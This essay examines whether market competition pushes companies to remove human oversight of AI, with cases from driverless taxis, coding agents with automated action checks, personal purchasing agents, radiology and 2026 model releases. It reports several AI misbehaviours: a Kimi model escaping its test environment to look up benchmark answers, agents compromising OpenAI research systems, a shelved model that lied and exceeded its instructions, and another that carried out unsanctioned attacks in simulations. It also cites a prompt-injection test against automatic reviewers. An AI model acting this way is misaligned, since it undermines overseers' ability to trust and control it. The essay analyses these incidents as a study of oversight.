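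Tesla's Cybercab, a newer vehicle designed for driverless use, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That number probably sounds worse than it is. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver aboard. We can't tell whether the Cybercab is more dangerous than Waymo's cars without knowing how many miles it drove. Tesla may also have private evidence from supervised driving. Still, its faster timetable fits the idea that a company trying to catch up will remove people sooner.

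### Coding agents and agents that shop

In most software work, no public body has to approve taking a person out of the loop. A coding agent reads files, writes code and runs commands, some of which can delete data or send it elsewhere. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that experienced users were more likely to let the agent run without manual approval. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have moved from being in the loop, where they approve the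 agent's actions, to being on it, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed.

Anthropic acknowledges that the change may partly reflect people getting round to adjusting their settings. People who didn't trust the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, which would make those who remained look more trusting. Most turns were still short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

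In August 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring step-by-step approval by default in Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. A separate AI check now reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic said in October that it would extend this to most of its other Claude apps.

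Anthropic's case for the change is that people were hardly checking. Users approved 97% of requests. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The results were:

| Who caught the dangerous command | Testers' sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the person and the AI check | 137 | 13.0% |
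| Only the AI check | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the person | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

Adding a person to the AI check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People's catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The AI check greatly reduces the value of a human check. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a person's time costs five cents per request. Without the AI check, having a person review every request is worth the money if a dangerous command does more than about $3,700 of harm. With the AI check, the harm has to exceed about $88,000, because the person catches few dangerous commands that the AI has missed. Some mistakes do cost that much, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

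The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so professional developers might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the agent and wants people to leave it running longer. Its evidence from real use is less convincing than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the AI check. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

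Many users had given up manual approval before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands. This is good evidence for Branwen's argument, because people removed themselves from the loop when the requests were tedious, without waiting for a tested replacement or anyone's permission. For them, the new default could mean more checking, though by a machine.

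Competition probably reinforced the change. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the AI check produced about 25% more code changes, though keener or more productive teams may have adopted it first. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, also offers an automatic reviewer and a mode with full access. In a test Anthropic commissioned, hidden malicious instructions succeeded in none of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models with the AI check, and in 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model with its automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. If customers care about such results, companies will have a reason to compete on how well their automatic checks work, even if none brings back manual approval.

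People have kept other kinds of control over coding agents. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected plans because they wanted something different, rather than because they had spotted a mistake, but they were still directing the work. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. The earlier experiments on silent faults showed that such a review can miss a lot.

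Coding agents are also doing more work. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show activity by these agents has more than doubled since late 2025. When an agent deletes the wrong files, the harm usually falls on the company using it, so that company has a reason to be careful. But if an agent leaked customers' data, the harm would fall partly on people who never chose to use an agent.

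Personal agents raise the same question for people who don't write software. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot with access to a connected account doesn't have to hand control back for each payment, as OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, did, so the user can give permission once for many purchases.

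Letting an agent buy things without asking each time needn't end oversight. A user could require approval for any purchase above $50 and check the account at the end of the week. If the agent bought the wrong $30 item, the user might lose $30 or return it at the shop's expense. The danger would be greater if small purchases added up unnoticed or the agent favoured sellers that paid its maker. Dots have been widely available for only a few days, too short a time to show how much control people will keep or what mistakes will cost them.

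### Why radiologists still sign

Radiology is the usual example of a profession that AI was expected to replace and didn't. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress* (2025). Vacancy rates were also at a record high.

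Doctors still sign the reports partly because the rules and payment systems are designed for that. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays for the interpretation of a scan only if a doctor does it and writes a report. Federal rules on mammograms require the report to name the doctor who interpreted the images. A hospital that let software work alone would risk losing that income and have to settle who was liable for a missed tumour. Mousa also found that some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses made by software alone.

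Hospitals also have reasons to keep radiologists that come from the work itself. Most AI products look for a limited set of problems, while a radiologist has to report whatever is in the image. Radiologists also choose the right scan, talk to patients and advise other doctors. One study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist would have about 18% of the working day free, and more scans could easily fill it.

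The rise in employment therefore doesn't show that human review improves diagnoses, or that hospitals would keep the radiologist's signature if they were free to drop it. In the experiments with chest X-rays, radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did no better on average. A shortage of radiologists is a reason to automate their work, and the rules may be the only thing preventing it. In that case, patients suffer from longer waits as well as from any errors.

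Regulators have sometimes allowed software to work alone. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that screens diabetic patients for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image, after a trial with 900 patients. In 2022, a chest X-ray system from Oxipit gained the European mark that let it report normal scans by itself. Both systems do a narrow task and needed evidence before they could be sold for unsupervised use. They are a better test of what hospitals want than ordinary radiology, because their buyers can choose whether to have a clinician read the images.

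### What removed the person

| Market | What people stopped doing | What people still do | Who allowed the change | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Approving each order | Set limits, certify controls, halt trading | The SEC | Mostly the trading firm, partly other traders |
| Driverless taxis | Sitting in the car | Answer requests for help, suspend service | State agencies in California | People on the road, then the company |
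| Coding agents | Approving each command | Judge plans, interrupt, review finished work | The developer and its customers | Mostly the customer, sometimes outsiders |
| Radiology | Little so far | Interpret scans and sign reports | Regulators, for a few narrow tasks | Patients |

Competition gave companies a reason to remove people in all four markets, but the timing depended heavily on who had the power to block it. Users of coding agents needed nobody's permission, and many dropped manual approval within months. Waymo spent years building a safety record and still had to wait for permits. Hospitals have had capable software for years but mostly still require a person's signature. Reliability alone can't explain these differences, because users let coding agents run unchecked with much less evidence of reliability than Waymo has.

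The consequences of delay also mattered, as Amdahl's law suggests. A medical scan can often wait for a person to review it, but a share order can't. A driverless taxi must react to traffic immediately, but when it can't find a way past a blocked road, it can usually stop and request help from a person.

Step-by-step approval has mostly disappeared, but people still set limits, answer difficult questions and shut systems down. Competition gives companies much less reason to remove these roles. On the invented wages above, Waymo would save about $20 a ride by removing the driver, but less than a dollar by removing the remote team. However, cheap oversight can also be poor. Knight's managers were watching their screen while the company lost $10 million a minute, and Waymo's agents see only the situations a car refers to them.

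Knight and Cruise both suffered badly after automating without adequate safeguards, which counts against the idea that the least supervised company always wins. But two failures can't establish a general rule, and people are more likely to investigate a company that collapsed than one that took the same risks and avoided disaster. Other brokers continued to trade automatically after Knight's failure, and other taxi companies continued to remove drivers after Cruise's.

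The claim that markets favour AI without human oversight would gain strong support if companies also began to remove the cheap, high-level controls. For example, a driverless taxi company might cut its remote team while its cars still needed help just as often, win customers through lower fares, and keep those customers after a serious accident. Similarly, companies using coding agents might stop reviewing finished work and grow faster than similar companies that still reviewed it, even after counting the cost of failures.

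The claim would be weaker if companies kept those controls where no law required them and were no worse off for it. Business customers of Claude Code offer an early test, because their administrators can turn off the AI check and require manual approval. If many do so for their most sensitive systems and grow as fast as their competitors, people can stay in the loop where it matters most. Hospitals offer another test if they are allowed to use the autonomous X-ray and eye-screening systems without a doctor. If they still pay a doctor to look, they must think the doctor's review is useful for more than meeting a legal requirement.

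## Whether careful AI developers lose ground

Many users of Claude Code gave up manual approval because it slowed them down. Developers face a similar choice when a safety measure delays a launch, uses computing power or makes a model worse at something customers want. If these drawbacks drive customers to rivals, careful developers should lose revenue or fall behind technically. Several events in 2026 look like tests of this, although other things changed at the same time, including model quality and government attention.

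### Safety training that customers wanted

Safety training can also make a product more useful, as Leike's example of InstructGPT showed. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the model using sample answers written by people and their rankings of the model's answers.

Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. On tasks where answers had to use only the information supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Scores on some reading and translation tests fell, but mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered most of the loss.

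People preferred the more truthful model, which supports the view that they select for helpful AI. But most of the safety decisions in 2026 concerned abilities such as hacking, which some customers want and other people have reason to fear.

### What Moonshot gave up

The Chinese developer Moonshot measured how much one such decision lowered its model's performance on hacking tasks. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The released version solved 81% of tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

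The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement, which was a small loss for the company but also did only a limited amount to address concerns about hacking. However, the released version scored below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash (85.7%), which the unreleased version would have beaten.

There is no sign that K3.1 Pro became uncompetitive in general. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). In early December it led the open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* But the coding score of the version without cuts is missing. If that version would have scored 70%, Moonshot gave up the lead in coding, a much bigger market,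 by removing the hacking material.

Moonshot's case counts against the strong claim that any constraint is fatal to a developer. It doesn't show that customers rewarded the constraint, and Moonshot had other reasons to act. In July, the White House had accused it of using banned chips, and in August, K3 drew scrutiny after escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) also places the decision amid growing fear of AI-powered attacks.

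Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do also allows more than it first seems to. With DeepSeek's model already at 85.7%, a release at 81% meets that aim, but one at 90.5% doesn't. If every open developer follows the same rule, the least careful of them determines how capable the others' models can be, and that limit rises each time that developer releases a more capable model.

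### What safeguards cost OpenAI

OpenAI mostly lost time and computing power. In July 2026, it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems in an incident that also involved a breach of Hugging Face. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

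OpenAI's 20% figure measures something different from the performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive even at 10%. It covers only the monitored work, and it doesn't make customers' answers worse. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, so it comes out of OpenAI's profits, at least at first. The burden also shrinks if computing keeps getting more productive. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every four months, a 20% surcharge on everything would set a developer back by about a month.

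OpenAI's own measurements suggest that its research as a whole barely slowed. On 7 August, the company moved its next model, Astra, into more secure environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

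These numbers are encouraging about how much a developer loses through restraint, but less so about how much restraint slows AI development. OpenAI lost time on its most advanced model but kept its researchers and computers busy, so the restriction set it back less than a full stop would have. Part of the apparent slowdown was a shift to other work.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after a delay for extra safety testing. It limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra still scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, against 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web (2026) reported. Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes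 on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

The wait evidently didn't put customers off. The simplest explanation is that they wanted the most capable model and got it, with restrictions on abilities that few of them needed. It isn't clear that the model was also safer. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, it carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. An expensive safety process doesn't guarantee a safe product, so we can't infer from Astra's sales how developers who deliver a safe product would fare.

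### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI made its clearest sacrifice on 28 September, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had done poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

The fault seems to have been closely related to the selling point. The new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An agent that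 keeps trying after a failure will finish more jobs, but it will also break more rules if it treats a locked account as another failure to get around. Selecting for agents that need less help could therefore spread rule-breaking that no buyer asked for, much as charging for tokens destroyed accuracy in the simulated market.

In this case, a developer saw the trait and rejected it, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a breeder. If Hendrycks is right, competition will make such refusals rare or short. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the failings. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the 17th of that month. The delay was fairly short, somewhere between two and a half and seven weeks from the planned October launch. That would support Hendrycks's view if OpenAI had lowered its standard to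 release the new model sooner, and Boudry and Friederich's if the new model met the standard that the old one failed.

It is hard to say how much the decision cost. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, but people who say they will switch don't always do it. The cost also depends on whether those who leave come back. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month and loses 3% of its revenue during a six-week delay. If those customers return with the next model, it has lost $45 million. If they stay away, it loses $360 million a year, and its rival has that much more to spend on the next model. Selection would have much effect only if the loss were permanent.

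OpenAI also had less to lose than a company with nothing else to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. It had reasons besides safety. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Sceptics could call it a publicity stunt to make the technology seem powerful, though Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The government had already shown that it might intervene. In June, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

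Law also accounts for some of the caution. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Rivals that sell in the same places face the same rules, so complying with them needn't put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Voluntary commitments are less secure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy highly capable models until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, but the company's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations. The Rundown AI points out that the framework also allows adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. That clause makes commercial sense, but it could allow one careless developer to loosen everybody's standards, as in the race model.

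In late November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They did not say how large that cost was, and a company asking for rules that bind its rivals has a reason to say that restraint hurt its competitive position. Still, the request is consistent with the view that careful developers need laws or agreements to protect them. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

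### Anthropic's promises and its revenue

Anthropic would be the best example of a careful developer that prospers, but people disagree about whether it is careful. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is probably the year's strongest evidence for Hendrycks's position, because the company named competition as a reason. Developers might also drop a promise because it was badly designed or because they no longer believed in the danger, but Anthropic was still warning about the danger.

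Two months later, Anthropic gave up sales for the sake of safety. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. About two months after that, on 9 June, it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may have used the time to build adequate safeguards, or it may have felt unable to wait longer. The dates fit both explanations, and a shortage of computing power for such a large model could also have contributed to the delay.

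Passing some requests to a weaker model puts a developer at only a small disadvantage overall. Suppose 3% of requests are affected, and the weaker model completes 70% of them where the stronger one would have completed 90%. The share of all requests completed then falls by 0.6 percentage points. Most customers would never notice, but a security researcher whose requests all fall within that 3% might well take the work elsewhere. Such safeguards could therefore lose a developer a few specialised markets without threatening its main business.

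Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious penalty for caution. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. A slowdown was likely even without Fable's safeguards, because a company can hardly keep more than doubling its revenue every three months. Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

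Crediting the growth to safety would be equally unjustified. Revenue grew after Anthropic withheld a dangerous model, but it also grew after the company abandoned its promise to pause, so the same reasoning would credit the growth to dropping caution. Good coding models and a fast-growing market would produce the same revenue whatever customers thought about safety.

Some people deny that Anthropic is a careful developer. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories said that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitments. If these critics are right, Anthropic's success is evidence that a developer can profit from looking safer than it is. That would fit Hendrycks's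 definition of fitness, which includes seeming useful as well as being useful. If they are wrong, Anthropic remains an example of a fairly careful developer among the leaders.

Anthropic's most recent decision doesn't settle whether careful developers lose ground. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. OpenAI's proposal for limits appeared hours later, which is consistent with a "race to the top". But Britain's prime minister also called for international agreement on human control that day, so both companies may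 have been responding to politicians as much as to each other.

### When the buyer objects to the constraint

Most customers who dislike a safety limit leave quietly, but the US Department of Defense objected publicly to Anthropic's limits. The department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run weapons without a person.

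The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings were mixed.

A large buyer wanted fewer constraints, the seller refused, and a competitor got the work. This closely matches Hendrycks's story. The dispute also bears directly on human oversight, because one of the limits at issue concerned weapons that act without a person's approval.

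Two details complicate this reading. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If its limits were really equivalent, which critics doubted, the department was objecting less to the limits than to a supplier having the power to enforce them, or to this supplier in particular. The punishment also went well beyond what an ordinary customer could impose. A company that dislikes Claude's restrictions can buy from someone else, but it can't tell every federal agency to do the same. The dispute therefore supports the view that governments can decide which systems spread, but it also suggests that a government may use this power against a safety limit.

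Anthropic's direct loss was small, since the contract was worth at most about 1.2% of what the company later earned in a single quarter. Claude also rose to the top of Apple's free app chart within days. Some consumers may have been rewarding the refusal, or may have just heard of Claude for the first time. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse on the same principle.

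### How long a careful leader has

A developer with a long lead can spend time on safety and remain ahead. For example, if it is seven months ahead of everyone else and spends two months building safeguards for a dangerous ability, anyone who wants that ability has to use the safeguarded version for the next five months. If its lead is only one month, a competitor will release an unguarded version first, and the delay will have kept the ability off the market for just that month.

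Epoch AI, a research group, judged in its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On that estimate, the trend would reach the same level around November. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters became public on 4 November. Moonshot says that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models at hacking, so it may not have matched Mythos Preview, but the time a leader has to hold back before others catch up is clearly a matter of months.

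The gap can be even shorter in coding, where K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 50 days after Astra's launch. Developers often aim at well-known tests, so this single result probably understates how far open models lag in ordinary use.

Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a closed developer can tighten its safeguards or withdraw a model after a disaster. Users can also train refusals out of an open-weight model. Refusals only hide knowledge, while Moonshot's method of removing material from the training data leaves the model without some of it, so an attacker has to put the missing knowledge back. However, the model still solved 81% of the tasks, so it kept most of the ability.

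Leaders can set norms even when their lead is short. Followers copy their methods, and Moonshot's decision came six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over the same kind of danger. But a norm spreads this way only while followers give up little by adopting it. Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score and kept its place in coding. The 2026 record contains no case of a follower giving up its main product because a leader had done so, and Jackson expects trailing companies to have the strongest incentive to push past safety concerns.

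### Data that would separate the explanations

Developers could settle part of the question by extending Moonshot's comparison to every major safeguard and every ability that customers pay for. They would train or run the same model with and without each safeguard and publish both sets of scores. If the scores differed only on dangerous tasks, a careful developer would have little risk of losing ordinary buyers. If the safeguards also lowered scores on coding and office work, Hendrycks's argument would apply to most of the market.

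Customer records could show whether buyers care. Anthropic knows which customers have had requests passed to a weaker model, and could compare their departure rate with that of similar customers who rarely triggered the safeguard. A random trial would be better, because customers who trigger it often may differ in other ways. The company could randomly vary how cautiously it treats customers' borderline requests, within limits it considers safe. It would need about 8,200 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in departures from 5% to 6%. OpenAI could check whether customers who relied heavily on agents cancelled more often than others in the weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and how many of those who cancelled had returned by the end of the year.

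Evidence about developers would have to come from inside the companies. Independent evaluators could record each model's safety standard before testing begins, then the result, the release date and any later change to the standard. After a few dozen releases across several companies, they could check whether developers lower their standards more often in the weeks after a rival's launch. If they do, competition is weakening safety even at companies whose revenue is growing. If standards change mainly after new laws or government requests, the people who write those rules have more influence than the market does. If developers keep both their standards and their customers when a rival pulls ahead, it would be much harder to argue that careful companies must lose ground.
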